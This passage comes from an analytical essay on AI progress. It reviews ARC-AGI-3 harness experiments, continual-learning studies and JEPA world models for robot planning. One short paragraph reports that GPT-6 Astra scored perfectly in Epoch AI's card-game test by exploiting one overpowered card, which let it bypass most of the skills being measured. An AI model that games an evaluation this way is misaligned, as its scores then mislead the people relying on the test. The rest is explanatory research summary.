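OpenAI gave only the combined effect of the two changes. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate them, starting with an artificial task. A model sees a fact early on, does some routine work, and later has to choose the fact from ten options. With the full history, a small OpenAI model called gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped the turn containing the fact but let the model look it up again, the model did so and was still right every time. When it couldn't look the fact up, it was right in 15 of 200 episodes, close to chance. A small Anthropic model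 showed the same contrast. As Lencevicius acknowledges, the task's design nearly guarantees the drop, but the result illustrates how easily an observer could mistake lost information for poor reasoning. A player can't look up most of what it knows about an ARC-AGI-3 game, because it had to work it out.

Lencevicius then ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. ARC Prize by then offered a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which has both of the features OpenAI had switched on, and Lencevicius moved from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter one step at a time:

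| Old turns | Prompt invites the model to take notes | Past reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3% |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8% |

At face value, the results suggest that an ordinary written summary and one sentence inviting the model to take notes recovered 86% of the difference, without access to its past reasoning. The exact shares are very uncertain. Each figure rests on a single counted run per game, and two runs of the same game in the Standard harness scored 58% and 18%. The share due to replaying the reasoning falls from 57% to 35% if one run that was replaced is counted instead of its replacement. Lencevicius also chose games in which the published gap was already large. But the effect of summarising is unlikely to be entirely noise, given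 its size and the results of the artificial task.

### A better model and a better harness

The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% that ARC Prize reported for GPT-6 Astra in September come from a larger set of runs on the semi-private games. It tried both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
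|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The cheapest Standard run cost $26,098, more than any of the Provider Adapter runs, which ranged from $17,332 at maximum effort to $23,457 with no reasoning. Reasoning effort hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter but affects it a great deal with the Standard harness, where the model does worse at low effort than with no reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A model with reasoning turned off may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort does it in private reasoning, which the harness doesn't keep.

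The figures allow a rough comparison between improving the model and improving the harness. At maximum effort in the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference of 55 points. Changing Astra's harness at the same effort added another 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which attributes both improvements to the model.

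The model did not necessarily matter more in general. Astra could gain at most 37 points from a new harness because it already scored 62.7%. At low effort, the harness alone raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%, a larger gain than the one from Sol to Astra. A proper comparison would also need Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same semi-private games. The nearest available figure is the 38.3% on the public games, which suggests that Sol would still have scored far below Astra with the two settings.

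The gain from the harness came from known parts, so it supports the assembly scenario, at least for these games. The 55-point gain from the model could have come from more computation, better data, practice on similar games or some new mechanism. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. Without that knowledge, nobody outside OpenAI can say which scenario the model's gain supports.

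Part of the improvement may have come from better note-taking. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote unusually dense notes, using an algebraic shorthand it invented for each game. One line could record the level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of several moving parts, and another could list the next three moves. A model that writes better notes loses less when the harness deletes its reasoning. If this explains some of the improvement, the newer model had partly solved on its own a problem that the Provider Adapter solves with software.

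ARC Prize has kept the Standard harness and now publishes both scores. Its first reason is comparability, since every company's model gets the same minimal interface. Its second is a belief that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, because the harness provides all the necessary information and lets the model decide what to write down. The second reason is less convincing. Human players can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so deleting a model's thoughts after every move gives it a handicap they didn't have. But a model that depends on its developer's own format for storing thoughts may be harder to use elsewhere, and the Standard score gives some indication of that.

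By December the gap between harnesses was still there. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these scores for the latest models:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

### Action efficiency

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected otherwise before the launch. It thought that even an AI system that solved a game would probably still need many more moves than a person to explore it, as brute-force programs do. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to binary, because once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

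This matters because Chollet's definition of intelligence is about efficiency, and many people had taken inefficient learning as the clearest sign of a missing piece. Within a single game, that inefficiency is no longer present. But the measure doesn't count what a model learned about games during training, or the computation it uses. Astra's run at maximum effort cost about $315 per game across 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game. Prices for computation tend to fall, so the cost is a weak argument for a missing mechanism. Prior experience is harder to dismiss, because Chollet's definition requires taking it into account and nobody has a good way to measure how much of it a language model has.

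### Larger harnesses

Developers have also built harnesses that do much more than preserve a model's memory. *Schema*, from the company Impossible Research and two universities, has a model play like a physicist. The model writes a program that describes the game's rules, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and then plans its moves inside the program before it makes them. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes another harness, in which agents also write models of the game in code and keep what they learn in a structured memory. GPT-5.6 Sol has played the same 25 public games in all of these setups:

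| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning retained, with compaction | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last figure is slightly inflated, because Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, took the games in which Sol had scored below 80, reran them at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Harness designers could also study the public games while building their harnesses. Even so, a July model with the right harness and unchanged weights did nearly as well on these games as the best September model did on the semi-private ones.

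These harnesses contain human ideas about how to investigate an unfamiliar world, such as forming a hypothesis and testing it before acting on it. *Schema* (2026) gives some evidence of how much these ideas add to a general-purpose coding agent, which can already run programs and keep notes. At maximum effort, Sol cleared 15 of the 25 games with OpenAI's coding harness and all 25 with Schema. In an ablation that removed planning, the agent modeled one level accurately but played it inefficiently. The program it had written predicted all 252 recorded changes correctly, but the agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions instead of 65.

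*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compares four approaches, from reasoning without such a program to repairing it automatically whenever a prediction fails. It concludes that a strong player also has to decide when a model of the game is worth building, and when to repair or ignore it. A designer can write a fixed policy for this, but an AGI would need to make these decisions itself in situations its designers hadn't considered.

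Some evidence suggests that better models need less of this machinery. Entrants in the open competition run smaller models offline. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which won the June round, credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images. The team's hand-built tools made the results worse. The third-placed entry had an elaborate framework for generating and judging candidate moves, but its best run had the whole framework switched off. Astra reached 99.9% without being given a planner or a checker. When ARC Prize gave it a sandbox for running code, it wrote its own maze solver, added rules for combat and patrols as it encountered them, and built a script to compare its predictions with what happened.

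That is roughly what one would expect from the bitter lesson. People first build a missing ability into the software, and later training produces it in the model. Both stages fit the assembly scenario only if the later training used known methods, and outsiders can't check whether Astra's did.

### "No Silver Bullets"

The open competition shows more clearly what goes into a successful system, because entrants have to use models they can download and run on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on the one for ARC-AGI-3. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from China with 176 billion weights.

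For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several agents independently write candidate programs for transforming the grids and test them on the examples. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent tests hypotheses with short bursts of actions. It records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the context window fills up. The system learns during a game only through its context and these files. It has no separately trained method of exploring and does not adjust any weights on the test games.

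Much of the remaining effort went into fitting the model onto the graphics card for the ARC-AGI-3 track, which holds 96 gigabytes. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 352 gigabytes. Frieder removed some of the experts in this mixture-of-experts model, stored the rest at three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. Frieder also moved part of the model's working data to ordinary memory, kept its state during tool calls so that it did not have to reread everything, and added a small network that guesses the next tokens to speed up writing. The agents' recorded actions provided data for reinforcement learning, and one of the chosen submissions in each track used the resulting weights.

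A year earlier, the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 had scored 24%. Frieder concludes that no single technique explains top-ranked performance, which comes from many complementary choices in design, inference and training. The assembled components all belong to familiar families of techniques, and a specialist in 2025 would have recognised nearly all of them.

Components can be complementary in ways that make their separate contributions hard to define. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) has an example from small models on other tasks. For a model with 9 billion weights, the harness included a ledger and a file of lessons from earlier attempts. With the ledger alone, the score was no better than the bare model's, within the noise. With both, it was 0.092 higher on held-out tasks, and removing the ledger from the full harness lowered the score by 0.145. Testing the ledger alone would therefore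 have missed its value. Most of the other components made no measurable difference to that model when removed, so some of what a successful system contains is probably unnecessary.

That makes a missing piece harder to find, because a mechanism may look useless in every experiment until someone combines it with the right other mechanism. Clune raised this worry when he counted the possible combinations of building blocks.

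### Symbols and search

A different approach is to build a system without a neural network to see what the network contributes. Case and Danger did this in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* to discover "what deep learning is missing". Their system, AlexNot, looks for the short program that best reproduces a puzzle's examples, and a person can read every step of that program. It uses evolutionary search, varying and selecting candidate programs, with help from hand-written detectors for basic concepts such as movement and counting.

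AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 each. Case and Danger then combined its answers with those of NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition. The combined answers scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which Case and Danger take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone.

Two systems that fail on different puzzles will usually do better as a pair, whatever they are made of, so the result doesn't show that neural networks are missing something. Faisal also reports that a neural network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, and Frieder's language model reached 87.22%. So ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require a symbolic engine like AlexNot's. The low cost is still remarkable, and it suggests that much of the computation in the larger systems is avoidable.

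But Frieder's agents also search over symbols, since they solve puzzles by running candidate programs that a language model writes. Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, sees Astra's algebraic notes as vindication. If he was right that symbols were a missing piece, developers could supply that piece with an ordinary programming language, or training could produce it without a dedicated module. Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

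### Limits of the games

These experiments hold the weights fixed, but those weights were trained to work under particular conditions. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately with that reasoning kept in the history, and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets too long. The official harness had removed conditions that Sol was trained under, and the two settings restored them. Part of the 25-point gain therefore depends on earlier training, and a model without that training might gain less from the same software. This doesn't support the missing-piece scenario, since the training method already exists. Gemini's improvement with plain written summaries suggests that some of the benefit is more general, though the evidence comes from only four games.

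The games are unusually well suited to a system that writes programs. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes them as discrete, deterministic, visually abstract and far simpler than the real world. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so an agent can test its program against everything it has seen, and one wrong prediction shows that the program is wrong. In a warehouse or a hospital, a wrong prediction might only mean that a sensor was noisy or that somebody moved a box. Each game also has a definite goal, though the player has to discover it, and a model only has to retain what it learns until the game ends. Keeping knowledge for months may require changing the model's weights, which none of these harnesses do during play.

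When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not prove AGI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the new test will focus on what the organisers call the invention gap, and its tasks will require a system to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

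## Experiments on learning after training

An agent that did an employee's job would have to keep learning for years, not just until a game ends. Continual learning is one of the pieces people most often call missing. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that nobody had yet worked out a technique that changes the model itself over time.

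*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, defines continual learning broadly enough to include agents whose weights never change:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for whatever the harness stores outside the model, such as notes, and $e$ for the agent's latest experience. The procedure $U$ uses $e$ to update $\theta$ and $s$. Today's agents normally change only $s$, because changing $\theta$ risks catastrophic forgetting.

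### Why new training erases old knowledge

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. It takes two inputs and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at zero. In task A, the inputs are (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the two weights rise together until both equal 1. In task B, the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. The second input is zero, so training on B changes only $w_1$, which rises to 3. The network now gets B right, but it outputs 4 on task A instead of 2.

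| Training so far | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B in alternation | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The network could have learned both tasks, but training on B alone does not lower $w_2$. One remedy is to keep practising A while learning B, as in the last row. Another is to allow only changes that preserve the answer to A. Raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount preserves it, and moving each by 2 leads to the same solution. In a language model, billions of weights serve many purposes at once, and nobody has a full list of the old behaviours to protect.

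Rich Sutton thinks people make too much of catastrophic forgetting. On a podcast page, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a small share of the least useful neurons. But the algorithm's best-known results are about a different problem, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn anything new, so a cure for forgetting in frontier models would need to be demonstrated separately.

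### Notes and long context

An agent can avoid overwriting its weights by storing new information outside them. *DYNA* (2026), for example, puts new facts in an external network of linked concepts for this reason. The difficulty is then storing the right things and using them well.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how well agents do this in six fields. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Halfway through, somebody renames the tables, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Each system also does the same questions with no memory of the earlier ones, as a baseline. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

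$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}$$

A system that averages 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%.

| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Notes that the model writes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
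| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Automatically extracted memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes that the model writes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The margins of error run from about 2.5 to 9 points, so some of these differences are too small to be meaningful. But none of the purpose-built memory systems clearly beat keeping everything, and the best system achieved only a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often stuck to an early mistaken belief even when feedback contradicted it.

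Those models were from the spring, and newer ones seem to take better notes. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, relays Anthropic's findings on the same database task. Sonnet 4.6 filled its memory with untested guesses, while the later Opus 5 recorded rules it had checked. Anthropic also had its models play *Pokémon Red*. Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, spent much of its effort searching them and won one badge. Fable 5 kept nine files and won four badges, and Opus 5.5 finished the game. Newer models also play better for other reasons, so badges are a poor measure of memory, but the drop from 413 files to nine suggests better judgement about what to keep.

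The research group Epoch AI has the clearest evidence of change over time. Its test uses *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game with 21 objectives that takes a person two to four hours. Models play it repeatedly, and once the software running them condenses the history, their notes are the only lasting record of details. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. The models also tried few of the possible card decks, even though most of the playthroughs didn't count towards their score. An experienced player's advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

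Epoch AI then started comparing each model's best score after eight practice playthroughs with its best score without practice. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, practice helped Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one setting, and other frontier models two or three more. The setup may have caused part of the earlier failure. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, found that the agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them, and suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether a model does this unprompted.

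GPT-6 Astra earned a perfect score on over half its attempts. Epoch AI traced this to one overpowered card, which it has since banned. The best human player had exploited the same card, so finding it was a legitimate discovery, but the card let Astra bypass most of the skills the test was supposed to measure.

OpenAI has also changed how its coding agent's memory works. The company says each compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. Astra can therefore keep notes across context windows and search the old windows for anything missing from the notes.

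Even with such tools, long sequences of professional work remain difficult for agents. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. These figures don't measure learning alone, because an agent may fail a level when the work is simply too hard, and it then gets no credit for the levels that follow.

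### Replay

Replay means mixing old examples into new training, like the alternation between A and B above. The brain does something similar. The hippocampus records experiences quickly and plays some of them back during sleep and quiet rest, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually, as 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) explains. In an influential 1995 paper, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued that the brain needs both systems because absorbing each new experience into the cortex at full speed would damage existing knowledge, as happens in artificial networks. The hippocampus can hold the experience in the meantime and feed it to the cortex in between older material.

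Developers who want to use replay often lack the old training data, because the company that trained a model rarely publishes it. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) start with a few old examples that are still available, have the model generate more like them, and record its answers before any new training. Their method, CPLUS, uses these answers to detect which parts of an update would conflict with the old behaviour, and shrinks those parts. It doesn't train on the answers. This resembles the second remedy in the two-weight example.

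The experiments covered five language models and four benchmarks. CPLUS reduced forgetting more than the existing methods did, and the same generated examples preserved more old behaviour when used in CPLUS than as ordinary replay data. Within one family of models, CPLUS also undid a larger share of the forgetting in larger models. If that trend continued up to frontier scale, forgetting would become easier to control as models get bigger, but the experiments didn't include models that large.

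Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called dreaming, in which Claude rereads the logs of earlier sessions between tasks to reorganise its notes and correct mistakes in them. In one game, 杨 reports, Claude had written down the wrong location for a building and kept walking into the same trap. Claude corrected the note by comparing it with the log while dreaming, and then got past that part of the game. Dreaming copies the hippocampus's replay but leaves out the step in which the cortex changes, because Claude's weights stay the same.

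### Changing a small part of the weights

LoRA, the technique that Hendrycks and colleagues would build on, adds a small correction to a model's weights. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million weights, the correction is the product of a 4,000 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,000 matrix. Together these contain 128,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Limiting the change in this way should disturb less of what the model has learned.

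O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by teaching a small open model, Qwen3-4B, 20 invented facts in sequence. They trained a LoRA correction for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. To show it could use this fact, the model had to infer that a Zorvathine container would not stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

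When O'Neill and colleagues taught every fact by repeating the same statement in two formats, the final model answered 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. In a further experiment, they varied the training for one early fact separately from the training for ten later ones. The model remembered the early fact about equally well however they had taught it. When they taught the later facts with varied examples, the model answered 44–48% of the questions about the early fact correctly, compared with 8–9% when the later training was repetitive.

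The size of the update seems to matter less than one might expect. Varied examples also helped when the team retrained all the weights, and making successive LoRA corrections overlap less raised accuracy on the harder questions only from 44.4% to 46.7%. Even when repetitive training had left the model unable to answer any question about a fact, the statement of the fact typically kept 69% of the increase in likelihood it had gained when the model learned it. Much of the apparent forgetting may therefore be a failure to use knowledge the model partly retains.

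The team also gave the original model each fact in its prompt, which is roughly what a notes file does, and it answered 91% of the questions correctly. The marking was more lenient, so this isn't directly comparable with the 46%, but the gap is wide, and 20 facts would fit in a short paragraph of notes. The test was hard for weight updates because the model is small and most of the facts contradict what it had already learned. Still, a method that loses about half of 20 facts is far from being able to absorb a year of work.

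### Memory that changes during use

Some researchers build the updating into the network. In test-time training, the model adjusts some of its weights as it reads, by learning to predict the text. Those weights store a compressed version of the text, so the model doesn't have to look back at every earlier word.

Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues tested learning after training in late 2025 with a transformer that could look back only a limited distance. Before deployment, they trained its starting weights so that later updates would work well. At 3 billion weights, the model benefited as much from longer texts as a standard transformer that looks back at everything, and it ran 2.7 times faster on texts of 128,000 tokens. Other fast designs, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, did not benefit in the same way.

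The experiment shows that a network can usefully change its own weights while it works. It doesn't show that the learning lasts, because it measured how well the model predicted the rest of the same text. *Continual Learning Exam* counts test-time training as continual learning only if the changes persist into later tasks. Asawa and colleagues similarly object that researchers have tested these methods on prediction and on inserting facts, which doesn't establish whether a system gets better at a job with experience. They also left such methods out of their own first evaluation.

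### Whether notes count as learning

Hassabis wants something deeper than putting a user's data in the context window, and Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts as a way of hiding a weakness. Under the definition in *Continual Learning Exam*, however, an update to $s$ counts as much as an update to $\theta$. People also rely on checklists and diaries, and we don't usually conclude that a surgeon hasn't learned anything because she uses a checklist.

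But the surgeon has changed in ways that the checklist doesn't record. An agent with fixed weights reads its hundredth note with the same understanding as its first. It also has to realise that a note is relevant before it can look it up, whereas a person's experience often affects what they notice. If these limits are serious, notes should help an agent a lot at the start of a job and then less and less, while a person would keep improving.

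But storing something in the weights doesn't guarantee understanding either. After repetitive training, O'Neill and colleagues' model could often state facts it couldn't apply. It scored 26 to 28 points higher when the researchers gave credit just for stating the fact. The same model could apply facts well when they were in its prompt, so in this case the notes produced more of what people mean by learning than training did. Asking how far the benefit of experience extends is more useful than asking where the system stores it.

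A good test would use four identical copies of an agent. The first spends several weeks on a job, such as managing one company's accounts, and keeps notes. The second gets the same experience but uses it to update its weights. The third gets no practice, and the fourth gets notes from an unrelated job, to check that any benefit comes from the content of the notes. All four then take on a different job, perhaps planning deliveries for another company. If the copy with notes from the first job does as well as the copy with updated weights, and keeps its lead over the unpracticed copy as the practice gets longer, it would be hard to argue that notes only imitate learning.

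### Practice on one task, performance on another

Researchers have run parts of this test. *CLIN* (2023) reported that an agent with fixed weights and stored notes scored 13 points higher on new tasks in a simulated science laboratory after practising on other tasks. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has agents complete two basic physical tasks before they attempt a harder one that builds on them. *MetaClaw* (2026) comes closer to the length of time the test needs, with 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays.

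Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant results in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents sequences of three to five machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. The problems in a sequence shared something, such as the kind of pattern to look for, but no solution worked unchanged on the next problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout the sequence, and another started afresh on every problem. Qin and colleagues scored the final solution to each problem. They also scored the best solution so far, averaged over the 30 minutes, which rewards finding good solutions early. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

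| Model | Benefit of experience, averaged over the 30 minutes | Benefit of experience, final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience helped every agent find good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. The experienced copies led the fresh ones by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. The advantage came from having a working solution earlier or starting with a better one. Once Qin and colleagues corrected for both, the experienced copies did slightly worse than the fresh ones for all five models, so experience had not made them better at improving a solution.

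Qin and colleagues also tried starting every agent afresh with written summaries from either related or unrelated problems. The related summaries gave three models better first solutions but slowed their search afterwards, while Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse. The final solutions were hardly better, and one very specific summary led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker type of model.

These results are moderate evidence against the idea that today's agents turn experience into general skill. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. The strongest models did well without any experience, so they had less room to improve, and a human expert might not improve much over five half-hour problems either. Qin and colleagues suggest trying hundreds of tasks, or tasks that take about ten hours.

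Nobody seems to have run the full test, which would give a frontier model weeks of practice, then a different job, and compare learning through notes with learning through weight updates. Existing studies examine weight updates in small models and notes in large ones, and they measure different things.

### Consequences for the two scenarios

The improvement on *Earthborne Rangers* favours the assembly scenario. Between July and October, the benefit of practice rose from about zero to as much as five objectives, while models still learned by writing notes in a text file. The gain required no new memory mechanism, whatever changed in the models' training. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* finds a similar trend in long tasks with realistic feedback, where agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months.

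A company may also be able to avoid forgetting by collecting what its agents learn at work and training its next model on that material together with the old data. This would be replay on a very large scale, and it requires no undiscovered mechanism. But it would be expensive and slow, and an agent that needs a new skill within days can't wait for the next model. As with the notes file, how much that matters depends on the definition of AGI.

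The best support for the missing-piece scenario comes from signs that the benefit of notes levels off. In September, Epoch AI stopped running samples of 18 playthroughs because they added so little over samples of ten, and Qin and colleagues' fresh agents caught up within half an hour. If stronger models also stop improving after a few days on a job, while people in the same job keep improving for months, better note-taking will look inadequate. Developers would then need a way to update a large model's weights repeatedly without damaging the model, and no method tested so far has done this even for 20 facts in a small one.

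## Experiments on modelling and acting in the physical world

Critics say AI lacks a world model that works in physical surroundings more often than they name any other missing piece except continual learning. GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of ARC Prize's games, but a kitchen is less predictable. Cameras are noisy, and a cup that slides at one push may tip over at the next. LeCun thinks a system won't learn to predict such a world from text and needs a network trained mostly by observation. Since 2025, researchers have tested such networks on real robots.

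### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts only its own encoder's output for the next scene, whereas a video generator has to predict every pixel of the next frame. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) trained such a network on more than a million hours of internet video. Training hides patches of each clip. An encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers called features, and a predictor predicts the features of the hidden patches. The correct features come from a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first. The slow updating helps stop the network from giving every scene the same features.

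V-JEPA 2 turns a colour frame of 256 × 256 pixels into features that take up more numbers than the frame itself contains (360,448 compared with 196,608). But training doesn't force the features to record each blade of grass, so the network can use them for things that help with prediction, such as the path of a moving object.

### How a robot plans with the model

Ordinary video doesn't show what a robot's own movements will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm, a common research robot, which people had operated by remote control. This predictor takes the features $z$ of the current image, the arm's position $s$ and a proposed series of movements $a_{1:T}$, and outputs the features it expects afterwards. The user supplies a photograph of the goal, which the encoder turns into features $z_g$. The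 planner then looks for

$$a^{*}_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

The planner searched for the movements whose predicted result was closest to the goal, measured by the sum of the absolute differences between their features. In one set of tests, it drew 800 random movements, kept the best, drew 800 more near those, and did this for ten rounds. The arm made the chosen movement, the camera took a new picture, and the search began again. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan.

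Assran and colleagues ran the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy (a network that maps images directly to movements). Octo had already learned from over a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on the full dataset that the 62 hours came from.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
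| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure averages ten trials in each laboratory, so small differences mean little, but the overall advantage is clear. The researchers did help the planner. They divided the pick-and-place tasks into stages by giving it two intermediate photographs and a fixed schedule for switching between them. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

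### Learned simulators

A robot can plan in the same way with a learned simulator, which generates video of what would happen next. Assran and colleagues tried this with Cosmos, an Nvidia model trained on 20 million hours of video, after training it further on the robot recordings. They compared it with V-JEPA 2 in one laboratory, where Cosmos reached a position in 80% of trials but never picked up an object and placed it. V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 50%. On the task of grasping a box, both models succeeded in 20% of trials.

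Cosmos needed four minutes to plan each movement. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) puts V-JEPA 2's speed advantage at about 15-fold, but V-JEPA 2 also considered ten times as many candidate movements, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. The comparison therefore tested speed as much as physical understanding. Cosmos might have chosen better movements if it had had time to consider more candidates. The team also knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

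Google has tried a different arrangement, in which a general model directs the simulator. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon steered a video model, Gemini Omni, through 33 steps to arrange five Scrabble tiles into the word ARGON. Argon wrote instructions for each short action, looked at the resulting frames and revised its next instructions. This all happened in generated video, where a hand can do things that a real hand can't.

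In another demonstration, Argon had to make Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, drop cans into a pedal bin. Argon built a model of the bin in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator, and practised balancing the robot on three legs there before the real robot stepped on the pedal. A system can therefore sometimes make up for a weak world model by using an older tool, in this case a simulator whose physics people wrote by hand.

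### Scaling up the JEPA approach

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, asked whether these models improve with scale as predictably as language models do. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on 23 public datasets, which contain 6,692 hours of action by 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error followed the law

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

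where $C$ is the computation used in training and $E$ is the floor that the error approaches. The exponent changes as $C$ grows, so the curve bends in a way that a simple power law does not. A fit to models of up to 2 billion weights predicted the errors of the two larger ones well. In a simulated kitchen, abilities appeared in a sensible order:

| Ability | Training computation at which it appeared (operations) |
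|---|---|
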